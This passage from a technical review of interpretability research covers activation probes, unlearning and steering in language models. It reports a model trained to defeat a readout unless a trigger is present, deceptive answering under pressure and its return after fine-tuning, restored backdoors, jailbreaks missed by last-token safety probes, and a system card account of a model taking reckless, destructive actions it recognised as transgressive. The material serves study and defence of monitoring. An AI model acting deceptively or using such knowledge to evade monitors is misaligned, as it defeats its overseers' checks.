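| Gemma-2-9B | Password lock | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Disrupted processing | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | RMU | 0.85 → 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMU | 0.85 → 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | 0.85 → 0.38 | 0.35 |

The recognition direction also has some effect on the output. Adding it at the tokens of a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Dingeto did not manage to show that the model needs the direction to answer correctly.

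Unlearning also affected other subjects. When Dingeto used RMU to remove only cybersecurity knowledge, recognition fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry.

A low reading does not prove that knowledge is gone. Dingeto trained one model to defeat the readout and to answer wrongly unless a trigger was present. Without the trigger, recognition fell to 0.34, close to the level for unknown questions, but with the trigger the model still answered 71% correctly.

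### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested Zephyr-7B-beta, and their results on it differ less than their conclusions do. Dingeto's recognition score for biology fell from 0.91 to 0.46 after RMU and to 0.51 after NPO, but both scores are still far above guessing. Dingeto calls the drop after NPO partial.

Some of the remaining conflict comes from different definitions of "erased." Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if fine-tuning might. Reisizadeh and colleagues require that neither the outputs nor the hidden states reveal it. Knowledge that no prompt can elicit but a decoder can recover is therefore erased only by Dingeto's definition. But the definitions can't explain why the two studies got different results when they measured hidden states.

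The decoders' extra training probably explains part of the difference. Dingeto fits the recognition direction only on questions the model can answer, so the fitting cannot introduce the forgotten answers. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) includes the kind of control that Reisizadeh and colleagues lacked. Kaleem taught two small models the birth cities of invented people, had them unlearn 48 of these, and compared them with models that had never learned those 48. The probes were never trained on the person they were tested on, and one person's birth city does not help predict another's.

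In the larger model, Qwen3-0.6B, a probe identified the correct city for 11–17% of the forgotten people after NPO and 10% after RMU, compared with 10% in the model that had never been taught about them. Probing could detect hidden facts when they were present. Kaleem also ran NPO with the lower layers frozen, so that the facts had to remain there. The model's answers showed just as much forgetting, but a probe on the last layer distinguished it from the never-taught model with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88. These results favor Dingeto's view that unlearning can do more than stop the model from stating facts.

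Yet some trace of the forgotten knowledge remained in the weights. Kaleem fine-tuned each model on half of the forgotten people and tested it on the other half. The improvement in accuracy on each person distinguished the RMU model from the never-taught one with an AUROC of 0.82, whereas the last-layer probe did no better than chance (0.50). Kaleem reports the same contrast for NPO, but it is weak, with AUROCs of 0.58–0.61 for relearning and 0.57–0.62 for the last-layer probe.

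The type of readout may explain the rest, especially for RMU. RMU is designed to scramble the hidden states for forgotten material, so a direction fitted on questions the model still answers normally would fail even if the information survived in another form. Reisizadeh and colleagues' decoders train on the scrambled states and can adapt to them, which would explain why RMU did well on multiple-choice questions but badly against the decoders. In Kaleem's RMU model, the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to the middle layers, still gave the forgotten cities higher scores than it did in the never-taught model.

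When a network stops reporting a feature, the signal for it may be almost intact or nearly gone, depending on which parts of the network unlearning changed. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained a tiny network to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained it to stop reporting one feature, B. When they kept the compressing half fixed, the network stopped reporting B and the AUROC of B's output fell to 0.505. Restoring a single number, the output's bias, raised it to 0.815. When both halves could change, restoring the bias did not help (0.501), and a linear probe on the compressed state performed close to chance (0.511). More flexible probes still found some trace of B.

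To separate the effects of training and readout, someone would have to apply both readouts to the same unlearned model and to one that never learned the facts. This is feasible for facts about invented people and authors, but much harder for WMDP, because models learn hazardous knowledge from many sources during pretraining.

### Why output tests cannot prove deletion

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no score computed from a model's outputs can establish that information is gone. Any model that passes a test based on such a score can be modified by adding the original model's last hidden layer beside its own, with zero weights from the added part to the output. The outputs stay the same, so the modified model also passes, but a probe can recover everything from it that it could recover from the original. A simpler case is an image classifier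 whose output for one class has been deleted. It can no longer predict that class, but its hidden layers are unchanged.

A test of unlearning therefore has to probe the network's internal layers and compare the results with those from a network that never saw the forgotten data. Even a network that has never seen the digit 3 may separate 3s from other digits because it has learned similar shapes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare each layer with several networks retrained without the forgotten data. They applied 14 unlearning methods to a digit classifier, and almost all of them reduced its accuracy on 3s to 0.6% or less. None of the approximate methods matched the retrained networks on every probe. Some left more information about 3s than retraining would, and others left less.

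*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports one test in which the unlearning method SCRUB reduced output accuracy to zero while a linear probe still reached about 75%. Comparing that 75% with the same probe's accuracy on a network retrained without the forgotten data would show how much of it is leftover knowledge.

In their main case study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an image classifier give the attacker's chosen label. They removed a few directions from either the last layer or a middle one, using validation data to choose between the two. This reduced the attack's success rate from 77–100% to 1.5–7.8%, depending on the trigger. When they edited the last layer, the features just before that layer still contained the trigger. One training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images then raised the success rate back to 76–100%, whereas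 a clean network given the same step stayed at 1–2%, so the step restored the backdoor rather than teaching it. When they edited the middle layer, restoring the backdoor took five steps. They tested no language models, but the proof does not depend on the type of network.

Outputs can still show that unlearning has gone wrong. Kaleem measured the log-probability of each forgotten city. In Qwen3, the average was −11.4 for the never-taught model and 23 to 46 lower after NPO. Some of this was general damage, since NPO also lowered the log-probability by 10 to 17 for the cities of people no model had learned about.

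NPO's loss may explain why it overshoots. Relative to the start, the strength of its push is 2σ(βr), where r is the change in the answer's log-probability. With Kaleem's β of 0.1, the push still has about half its initial strength when the answer reaches the never-taught level, so the loss keeps lowering it. The low log-probability shows that the model differs from one that never learned the facts, but not that it still contains the city. If NPO had lowered only the correct city, a probe could have found it by picking the lowest-scoring city, but Kaleem's probes did little better than on the never-taught model.

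### Unlearning a deceptive habit

Unlearning deception is different because the model should keep the facts but stop misstating them. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a DeepSeek model called R1 for short. They collected questions that a model answered correctly in a neutral setting but falsely under pressure, which usually came from a system prompt telling it to agree with the user. They then trained the model to give its answer from the neutral setting even under pressure, a method they call counterfactual distillation.

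Deception on new questions fell from 66.6% to 0.7% in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in R1. But the models had largely learned to ignore the system prompt. They kept only 2 of 30 harmless secrets, such as a surprise party, compared with 27 and 28 before. In a second method, PACT, the training examples begin with the model acknowledging the pressure and deciding not to let it change the answer. The training also included harmless uses of system prompts. This reduced deception to 1.0% and 2.5%, and the models kept 28 and 25 of the secrets.

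Tang and Khanna then probed the models trained with counterfactual distillation. At the last token of the prompt, a probe still distinguished pressured from neutral prompts with 93–99% accuracy, compared with 99% before distillation. The probe detects which kind of prompt the model has received, information that a model needs in order to follow legitimate system prompts. It does not detect deception, so its high accuracy does not show that unlearning failed.

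The change was in how the later layers represented the pressure. At layer 8, the direction from neutral to pressured prompts was nearly the same as before, with a cosine of 0.88 in QwQ and 0.95 in R1. At layer 56 of 64, the average score of pressured prompts along the original direction fell from +176 to −171 in QwQ and from +210 to −126 in R1. The models apparently still detect the pressure in the early layers and then counteract its effect.

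Tang and Khanna suggest that a few training steps can cancel this late shift, which would explain how easily the habit returned. Ten steps on deceptive examples raised the share of answers that an automatic check flagged as deceptive from 1.1% to 65.2% in QwQ and from 4.9% to 82.5% in R1. In models trained with PACT, the share rose almost as high, to 59.3% and 78.6%. The examples did more than teach deception from scratch, because the same ten steps made the original models deceive on only 44% and 31% of the questions they had previously answered without deceiving.

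The explanation remains untested because the researchers did not directly reverse the late shift to see whether deception came back. They tried to predict from the hidden states which questions the original models would answer deceptively, but the AUROC was at most 0.68 for QwQ and 0.58 for R1, too low to show whether any internal sign of an upcoming lie had survived the unlearning.

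## When monitoring one component and changing another fails

A developer who used Tang and Khanna's probe for pressure to check their repaired models might have wrongly concluded that the training had failed. Wrongly concluding that an intervention worked is probably more dangerous, and this can happen when the intervention stops a probe from firing but leaves the behavior unchanged. A monitor can also fail because it reads the wrong token, or because developers trained the model further after fitting the probe.

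### The probe's reading changes but the behavior does not

In the two-neuron example, truth raises neuron A and leaves B alone, but the best probe scores a state by A − 0.8B. Suppose the later layers use only A, and someone tries to remove truth from the state (1, 0) by ablating the probe's direction. The squared length of (1, −0.8) is 1.64, so ablation gives

(1, 0) − (1/1.64)·(1, −0.8) = (0.39, 0.49)

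The probe's score is now 0.39 − 0.8·0.49 ≈ 0, but A, which drives the output, still has 39% of its original value. Ablation sets this probe's score to zero for every state, so a score of zero is not evidence that the intervention worked. A new probe trained on the ablated states could still tell true from false with an AUROC of 0.63. Ablating along A instead would have removed the whole effect.

A push can also work at one layer but fade in later layers. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) found such a case in speech recognition, described in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*. Speech recognizers make more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others. In recordings of people reading the same English passage, the recognizer HuBERT got 12.0% of words wrong for native Spanish speakers and 3.3% for native English speakers. Probes can identify such groups from the recognizer's hidden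 states, so one possible remedy is to push the states of the group with more errors toward those of the group with fewer.

The researchers tried this on HuBERT and two other recognizers, Whisper and Wav2Vec2, each with 24 layers. They first trained probes at every layer and measured them by macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives each group equal weight. At the best layers, the sex probes scored 0.92 to 0.94, where guessing gives 0.50. The accent probes scored 0.54 to 0.70 and the age probes 0.35 to 0.40, where guessing gives about 0.2.

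They then added either the mean difference between two groups or the probe's direction to one layer, at every moment of the recording. They tried many combinations, then selected 22 and ran them again. Eighteen lowered the error rate, all by less than 0.7 percentage points, and only nine of these reductions were statistically significant. For four of these runs, the table compares the errors with the share of recordings that a probe at the next layer assigned to the target group.

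| Recognizer | Push | Direction | Assigned to target group | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Male to female | Probe | 5.5% → 99.9% | 12.81% → 12.57% |
| HuBERT | Teens to forties | Mean difference | 17.9% → 98.5% | 27.62% → 27.18% |
| HuBERT | Spanish to English | Mean difference | 2.8% → 47.2% | 11.96% → 11.27% |
| Wav2Vec2 | Male to female | Probe | 8.1% → 99.9% | 36.76% → 36.88% |

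Errors fell most in the run where steering changed the probe's output least. In Wav2Vec2, steering succeeded almost completely as measured by the probe, but the error rate rose slightly, possibly by chance. The shift had also disappeared by the last layer, where the probe assigned about 40% of the recordings to the target group with or without steering. In the Whisper run, errors barely fell even though the probe still classified 96.5% of the recordings as female at the last layer, so fading does not explain that result.

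Probe accuracy did not reliably predict the best layer for steering. For the speaker's sex in Whisper, the rank correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of steering at that layer with the mean difference was 0.004. The probe was most accurate at layer 9, but steering worked best at layer 23. For the speaker's age in HuBERT, however, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for the probe and 12 for steering. A probe can therefore narrow the search for a steering layer in some models, but identifying those models requires testing steering directly.

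This study is stronger evidence against trusting the probe's reading than against steering itself. A speaker's group may not cause the errors, since the groups could also differ in recording quality or speaking rate. Bourrel and colleagues did not include random directions for comparison in the final tests, so even the small gains may have little to do with the groups. The largest gain comes from only 36 recordings.

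### Detection directions that do steer

Beaglehole and colleagues, in work later retitled *Toward universal steering and monitoring*, provide the best evidence on the other side. They train a nonlinear classifier f to detect a concept and calculate its gradient ∇f at each training example, which shows how the classifier's output changes as the hidden state x moves. They then average over the n examples:

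M = (1/n)·Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

On average, the classifier is most sensitive along the top eigenvector of M. For a linear probe, every gradient is the probe's weight vector, so the method would return the probe's direction. The researchers steer the model by adding a direction found this way at every layer.

They used this to make two models rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, and another language model rated the results. Their direction did best, and the directions from linear and logistic regression also beat the mean-difference direction. For translation between human languages, all the methods did about equally well. They could also set the rating a model gave anywhere from very low to very high, using directions learned from product reviews with numerical ratings.

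For JavaScript, the probe steered better than the mean difference, which reverses the usual ranking. The training prompts may explain this. To find a direction for a language, the researchers used prompts that asked the model to translate into that language or back into the original one. The two classes therefore differed in what the model was about to write, and a direction that detects upcoming output is likely to be close to the one that produces it. Another possible explanation is that the researchers, unlike Sadeghi and Becker, did not hold side effects equal. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

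Beaglehole and colleagues are surprised that classification finds directions that can steer a model. They draw an example of two classes that a straight line separates easily, even though turning one class into the other requires a shift along a direction in which the classes overlap. In that case, a perfect detector would be a poor steering vector. The detection direction is still a sensible first candidate for steering, as long as success is judged by the model's output.

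### The behavior changes but the probe's reading does not

The opposite failure can also occur in the two-neuron example. Subtracting (1, 1.25) from the state (1, 0) gives (0, −1.25). Neuron A is now zero and no longer affects the output, but the probe still reads 0 + 0.8·1.25 = 1.

Few real interventions would move a state in just this way. More often, the intervention acts on a later stage than the one the probe reads, or the probe detects something that the intervention was not meant to change. A harm detector can keep firing after fine-tuning has changed whether the model refuses, and a probe can still read knowledge that unlearning has stopped the model from stating. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes how fine-tuning suppresses behavior quickly while representations drift slowly. A probe applied soon after such training could therefore show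 little change even if the behavior has changed a great deal.

This is a practical problem for monitors that watch a conversation as it happens. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) say such a monitor should raise an alarm when a user asks for help with a cyberattack, so that the system can steer the model toward a safe reply. If the model then refuses, the score should fall, because otherwise the monitor will block the refusal too. Developers have often trained probes with a single label for a whole turn or conversation. A label for the whole conversation marks a refusal as harmful whenever the request was, so it can't be used to test whether the probe distinguishes the two.

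Alfano and colleagues, who work at the AI company Reflection AI, instead divided conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language model labeled every chunk as harmful or safe, or left it unlabeled if the case was unclear. Their probe gives each token t a score s_t, and the loss for a chunk with label y is

L = Σ α_t·ℓ(s_t, y), with α_t ∝ exp(s_t/η)

where ℓ is the usual classification loss for one token and η is a constant. The weights α_t emphasize the highest-scoring tokens. In a harmful chunk, training therefore rewards a high score at some token, and in a safe chunk it pushes down the scores most likely to cause a false alarm.

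The resulting probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. The researchers had set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a set of benign conversations. Some of the probe's advantage may come from having learned the labeling method, which produced both the training and test labels. The detection rate also does not measure how quickly the alarm stops after a refusal.

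### The probe reads the wrong token

A jailbreak often hides a harmful request inside a role-play or a long set of instructions. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested probes that read only the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. The design comes from SafeSwitch, a safety system that uses such a probe to switch on a separate component that produces refusals. If the probe misses a harmful request, that component never runs.

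Doda trained probes for three models on plain harmful and benign prompts, then tested them on new harmful requests, the same requests inside jailbreak templates, and harmless XSTest prompts that sound alarming. The table also includes a second detector, which reads the user's whole message.

| Model | Plain requests detected, last token | Disguised requests detected, last token | Disguised requests detected, whole message | Harmless prompts flagged, last token | Harmless prompts flagged, whole message |
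|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

Lowering the threshold of the last-token probe would catch more disguised requests, but the probe already flags many harmless prompts. A larger probe did not reliably help. The original probes first compress the hidden state to 64 numbers. Using 1,024 numbers instead raised detection of disguised requests to 78.0% in Llama but lowered it to 55.7% in OLMo3.

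A probe that compresses the state to 64 numbers responds to only 64 of the state's 4,096 dimensions. Those 64 dimensions contained 9–13% of the squared length of the mean difference between harmful and benign training prompts. They contained only 2.4–3.5% for the difference between missed jailbreaks and benign prompts, not much more than the 1.6% expected for a random direction. The probe therefore picked up very little of what distinguished the missed jailbreaks from benign prompts at the last token.

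Doda then applied the same probe to every token. The original request could be found word for word in 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks, and the probe fired there every time. However, the probe also fired somewhere in every harmless XSTest prompt, which weakens this evidence. Taking the highest score over all tokens would flag 100% of both the jailbreaks and the harmless prompts. Training a probe only on last tokens doesn't constrain how it scores other tokens.

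The whole-message detector gives better evidence that the earlier tokens contain useful information. Doda fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to benign ones. Such a model treats a sequence as switching between a few unobserved states, and assigns it a probability. For a message of T tokens, the score is

s = (1/T)·(log p_harmful − log p_benign)

This detector caught 90–95% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probe missed, with fewer false alarms. But Doda put only harmful requests into jailbreak templates, so the detector may partly be detecting the templates or the message length. Running the detector on harmless requests in the same templates would test this. Doda treats the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished defense.

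The last token may also be a poor place to detect harm because, as Zhao and colleagues found, the last template token mostly reflects whether the model will refuse. A probe there may partly detect an upcoming refusal, so it may miss harmful requests when a jailbreak prevents the refusal.

Probes that read every token can do badly on long prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found this with probes they had trained on short prompts to detect requests for cyberattacks. If a probe averages its score over the prompt, 20 tokens that each score 10 points above the rest raise the average by 1 point in a prompt of 200 tokens, but by only 0.01 in one of 20,000. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, raised too many false alarms on long prompts.

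Their solution, MultiMax, scores each token along several learned directions v_h and adds up the highest score for each direction:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

Here y_j is the hidden state at token j after a small network has transformed it. A short harmful passage now counts the same however long the prompt is. Taking a maximum failed for Doda but worked here, probably because Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on all the tokens of harmful and harmless prompts. That training teaches a probe to give low scores to the tokens of harmless prompts, which Doda's probe was not trained to do.

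### Later training leaves the probe behind

Developers often fine-tune a model after someone has fitted a probe to it. The training may change how the model produces a behavior and thereby move the hidden states that the probe reads. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often this spoils a probe. He trained probes on two chat models, updated the models in twelve ways, and applied the unchanged probes to the updated models. He used four kinds of probe, six layers and five training runs for each, which gave 2,520 comparisons.

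Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43–54% of cases, and in about 14% the AUROC ended below 0.70. Probes for personal information were affected most, with large drops in 57% of cases across all updates, compared with 36% for harmfulness. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between quantization and fine-tuning for refusal.

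New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information had usually moved rather than vanished. Realigning the updated model's hidden states, without any labeled examples, also fixed all 111 of the spoiled probes on which Duan tested it.

Reinforcement learning may do more lasting damage to probes. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as a model trained on coding tasks. A probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss. Training a model directly against a probe can also make the probe unreliable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that a fixed probe's score can fall while the undesired behavior persists.

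A probe can still work after a large change in the representation. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models. He then applied them unchanged to chat models built on those bases and to reasoning models made by training the same bases on another model's reasoning. The mean difference between the representations of unsafe and safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of prompts.

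If the difference between two classes, such as harmful and harmless prompts, rotates by 30 degrees and nothing else changes, a fixed probe keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of their separation. Suppose the classes start 3 standard deviations apart and the scores are normally distributed. The AUROC then falls only from 0.98 to 0.97, but the share of harmful prompts detected falls from 75% to 61% when the threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The median AUROC of Duan's harmfulness probes likewise fell by 0.024, while the share of harmful prompts they detected at the same 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

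The two studies overlap most on XSTest, and their results there agree. Of the four kinds of probe Duan trained, the one trained on XSTest was the most stable, with large drops in only 8% of cases. This may be because XSTest is a favorable test. Tsatsos found that his probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful in another collection, so a probe can remain stable after an update and still be a mediocre detector of harm.

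### Probes in deployed systems

AI companies already use activation probes as monitors, mostly as a first check that takes little compute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, describes a two-stage defense against cyberattacks. A probe on the model's activations screens all traffic to Fable 5, the public version, and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model then takes over. In a test that asked for working attacks on known flaws in a browser engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. This figure measures the safeguards as a whole, not the probe alone.

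Google has drawn on Kramár and colleagues' findings to deploy misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. In the researchers' tests, a language model checked only the roughly 8% of cases in which the probe's score was neither clearly low nor clearly high. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense. Reflection AI's probe is also fast enough for live use. Running it on one additional GPU while the company's model served 64 simultaneous users slowed text generation by only 0.6%.

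None of these systems needs a probe direction that also works well for steering. When the probe flags a conversation, the system blocks it or hands it to another model, so a mismatch between detecting harm and producing a refusal does no damage and can even help. Because Latent Guard's harm signal did not depend on refusal, it could catch harmful requests that a model accepted. Duan calls his most stable probe a monitor of refusal and compliance, but its labels describe whether the prompt is unsafe, not what the model does. Fine-tuning for refusal left that probe comparatively stable, so a developer could change when the model refuses and still keep the monitor.

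Anthropic also uses internal activations to study misbehavior by its own models. An earlier system card includes large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning. The card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicates awareness that these actions are transgressive. Whatever this activity represents, it does not stop the model from acting. A probe could still detect it and alert a person or another system, but strengthening it might not prevent the behavior.

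## Causal tests of whether a detector and a producer correspond

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change that information and watch the output. The result is hard to judge for a concept like deception, because nobody knows exactly what a model should write after its deception score rises by a given amount. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) therefore chose two cases in which they could work out the correct output. In both, intervening with the probe that best fitted its data had almost no effect on the output.

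### Swapping birth years between people

In one case, they gave Llama-2-7B a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so that the next digit would be the decade. They did this for 8,000 people, using the layer 8 hidden state at the last token of each name. To turn the model's answer into a single number, they averaged the ten digits, weighting each by its probability.

They tested directions with an interchange intervention. This takes two people, say a base born in the 1920s and a source born in the 1980s, and runs the model on the base. Along one direction v, it replaces the value in the base's hidden state with the source's value:

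h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

The intervention replaces the score along v with one that occurs for another person and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. In ordinary steering, by contrast, the researcher chooses the strength freely. If the model represents birth year along v, its answer should move from 2 toward 8.

A direction is intervention-faithful to the extent that intervening on it changes the output as it should. Emneby and colleagues measure this with the intervention loss, the average squared difference between the model's answer after the swap and the source's true decade.

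They compared three directions. Two came from regression probes, which predict a number (here the birth year) instead of a class. The unregularized probe minimizes only the squared error, while the ridge probe also penalizes large weights. The third came from distributed alignment search, a method introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). This method starts from a random direction, performs many interchanges, and adjusts the direction by gradient descent until the outputs match the sources. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns how many dimensions to swap.

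| Direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularized probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
| Alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

Predicting the average birth year for everyone would give an error of 1, so the unregularized probe fits its data very well. But intervening along its direction gives a loss of 13.7, the same as not intervening. The other two directions roughly halve the loss. Even alignment search leaves the answer off by about 2.5 decades, compared with 3.7 without intervention, so none of these directions fully controls the birth year.

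The unregularized probe predicted better than the ridge probe only on the people it was trained on. When the researchers held out a fifth of the data, its error rose from 0.05 on the training people to 0.38 on the others, while the ridge probe's error barely changed (0.27 to 0.28). An ordinary accuracy test on held-out people would therefore have exposed the problem in this case. The researchers did not check the intervention losses this way. They ran alignment search and chose the ridge penalty on the same people whose losses they report, which probably makes both methods look slightly better than they are.

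### Why an unregularized probe points along quiet directions

The explanation is easiest to see along the principal components of the hidden states, which are perpendicular directions whose scores are uncorrelated with one another. The probe's weight on each component then depends on that component alone. Let z_j be person j's score along one component and f_j the person's birth year, both measured from their averages. The ridge probe chooses the weight w that minimizes

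Σ(w·z_j − f_j)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by the number of people, n, gives

w = cov(z, f) / (var(z) + λ/n)

At λ = 0 this is the unregularized probe, which divides the covariance by the variance alone, so a component that hardly varies can get a large weight even if its covariance with birth year is tiny. A component unrelated to birth year will still have some covariance with it by chance, typically about σ_z·σ_f/√n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the score and the birth year. Dividing by the variance σ_z² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ_z·√n), which grows without limit as σ_z shrinks.

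This example uses invented values for two components, with σ_f = 1 and n = 8,000. The model uses one component, which has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with birth year. The other is useless, with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a chance covariance of 0.00011 with birth year. Without regularization, the useful component gets a weight of 0.25 and the useless one gets 1.1. With λ = 10,000, the penalty that worked best for Llama, the weights become 0.19 and 0.00009.

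As λ grows further, the weights become proportional to the covariances, which are the regression counterpart of the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker's series of directions, from the probe to the mean difference, has the same structure. In Llama, the ridge probe moved closer to the alignment-search direction as λ rose, then away from it when λ became too large. The chosen ridge direction gave little weight to the top principal component, which had about 6,700 times its variance, so the probe was not simply converging on the direction with the most variance.

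Emneby and colleagues also tested whether many components that are useless individually could be effective together. They ran alignment search within the 100 components that the unregularized probe weighted most heavily and found no direction that changed the answer. The check is incomplete because these components held only about a third of the probe's squared weight.

The interchange also barely moves the state along a direction that hardly varies. The standard deviation along the unregularized probe is about 0.14, compared with 2.9 along the alignment-search direction. A much larger push along the probe might change the answer, but that would not show that the model normally uses that direction.

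### A network whose beliefs can be calculated

The other case is a small transformer trained to predict sequences from a process with three hidden states. At each step, the process emits a symbol and may move to another state. The best possible predictor tracks the probability that the process is in each state. Anyone who knows the process can calculate these probabilities for any sequence, and how any change in them should affect the predictions.

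The researchers used every sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling could not produce chance covariances. The unregularized probe still put 91.5% of its squared weight on a single direction with almost no variance. It recovered the beliefs almost perfectly, but steering with it had virtually no effect. The ridge probe predicted the beliefs less accurately, yet its intervention loss was about 110 times lower. Some low-variance directions must have a small covariance with the beliefs for another reason, which the researchers do not identify.

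Testing on held-out sequences would not have revealed this failure, because the unregularized probe had a tenth of the ridge probe's error on them but did not steer the model. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ by its effect in interventions. Their theory explains why regularization removes one cause of failure, but it does not guarantee that the model uses the remaining direction.

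The theory covers probes that predict numbers, whereas most safety probes classify texts. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a related instability in a logistic regression probe for truth. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% regardless of regularization. But of the sparse autoencoder features that ranked in the top 30 for either the unregularized or the most strongly regularized probe, only 7% ranked in the top 30 for both. High accuracy therefore did little to determine the probe's direction. Similarly, when Kazei refitted a refusal probe on hidden states from before the final normalization, its accuracy stayed the same but its effect on the output was halved.

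### Adding, removing and swapping

Steering, ablation and interchange test different claims about a direction, so a researcher should run all three.

| Test | What a change in behavior supports | What could explain no change |
|---|---|---|
| Add the direction | Pushing there can produce the behavior | Wrong layer or too small a dose |
| Ablate it | The model was relying on something along it | Another component does the same job |
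| Interchange it | Natural differences along it affect the output | The concept occupies more dimensions |

Ablation is the most direct way to check whether a model uses a direction that detects a concept with statistical significance. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports ablations of directions that detect capitulation, in which a model gives in and changes its answer. Ablating directions with detection scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, while ablating one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. Even the direction that scored 0.632 detected capitulation significantly better than chance. Three ablations are too few to establish a threshold score, but they do show that statistically significant detection is not evidence that the model uses the direction.

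Even when an interchange succeeds, it can remain unclear what the direction represents. In the study that introduced alignment search, one representation perfectly matched a variable for entailment (whether one word implies another), but the researchers then found that they could break it down into representations of the individual words.

All three tests need comparison with random directions, since Luikham's random directions alone made about a third of fabricated replies honest. If the tested direction is no better than random, it has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19 random ones. The pushes should also have equal side effects, as in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) instead compares methods at an equal relative change in the hidden state. This is easier to calculate but less strict, because two changes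 of the same size can disturb the output by very different amounts.

Bhalla and colleagues also measured whether the text stayed grammatical and relevant to the prompt. Without this check, incoherent output could be mistaken for evidence that the model had stopped lying. Their interventions often damaged the text, and simple prompting did better.

The dose should be about as large as the differences that occur naturally along the direction. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that some experiments multiply a feature by up to 15. They also show that a modest push can take a state outside its natural range. In one of their examples, a small network sorts states into classes A and B:

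A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)

B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The mean difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network classifies as A only because of a unit that plays no part in telling natural A states from B states. This unit computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and passes the result on only if it is positive. The result is never positive for the four natural states, but it is 0.5 for the shifted state. The switch to A therefore does not confirm that the direction represents the class.

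In an extended version of the network, a signal from the context normally changed the answer only when its strength was above 1. After the same intervention, a strength of 0.75 was enough. A test on prompts where this signal is weak would miss the change, so new and varied prompts are important. Checking individual prompts also helps, because an average can hide failures. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used mean differences to steer Llama-2-7B toward 36 behaviors. The average effect was positive, but on about a third of prompts the model moved away from the intended answer.

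### Comparing the detector and the producer in one table

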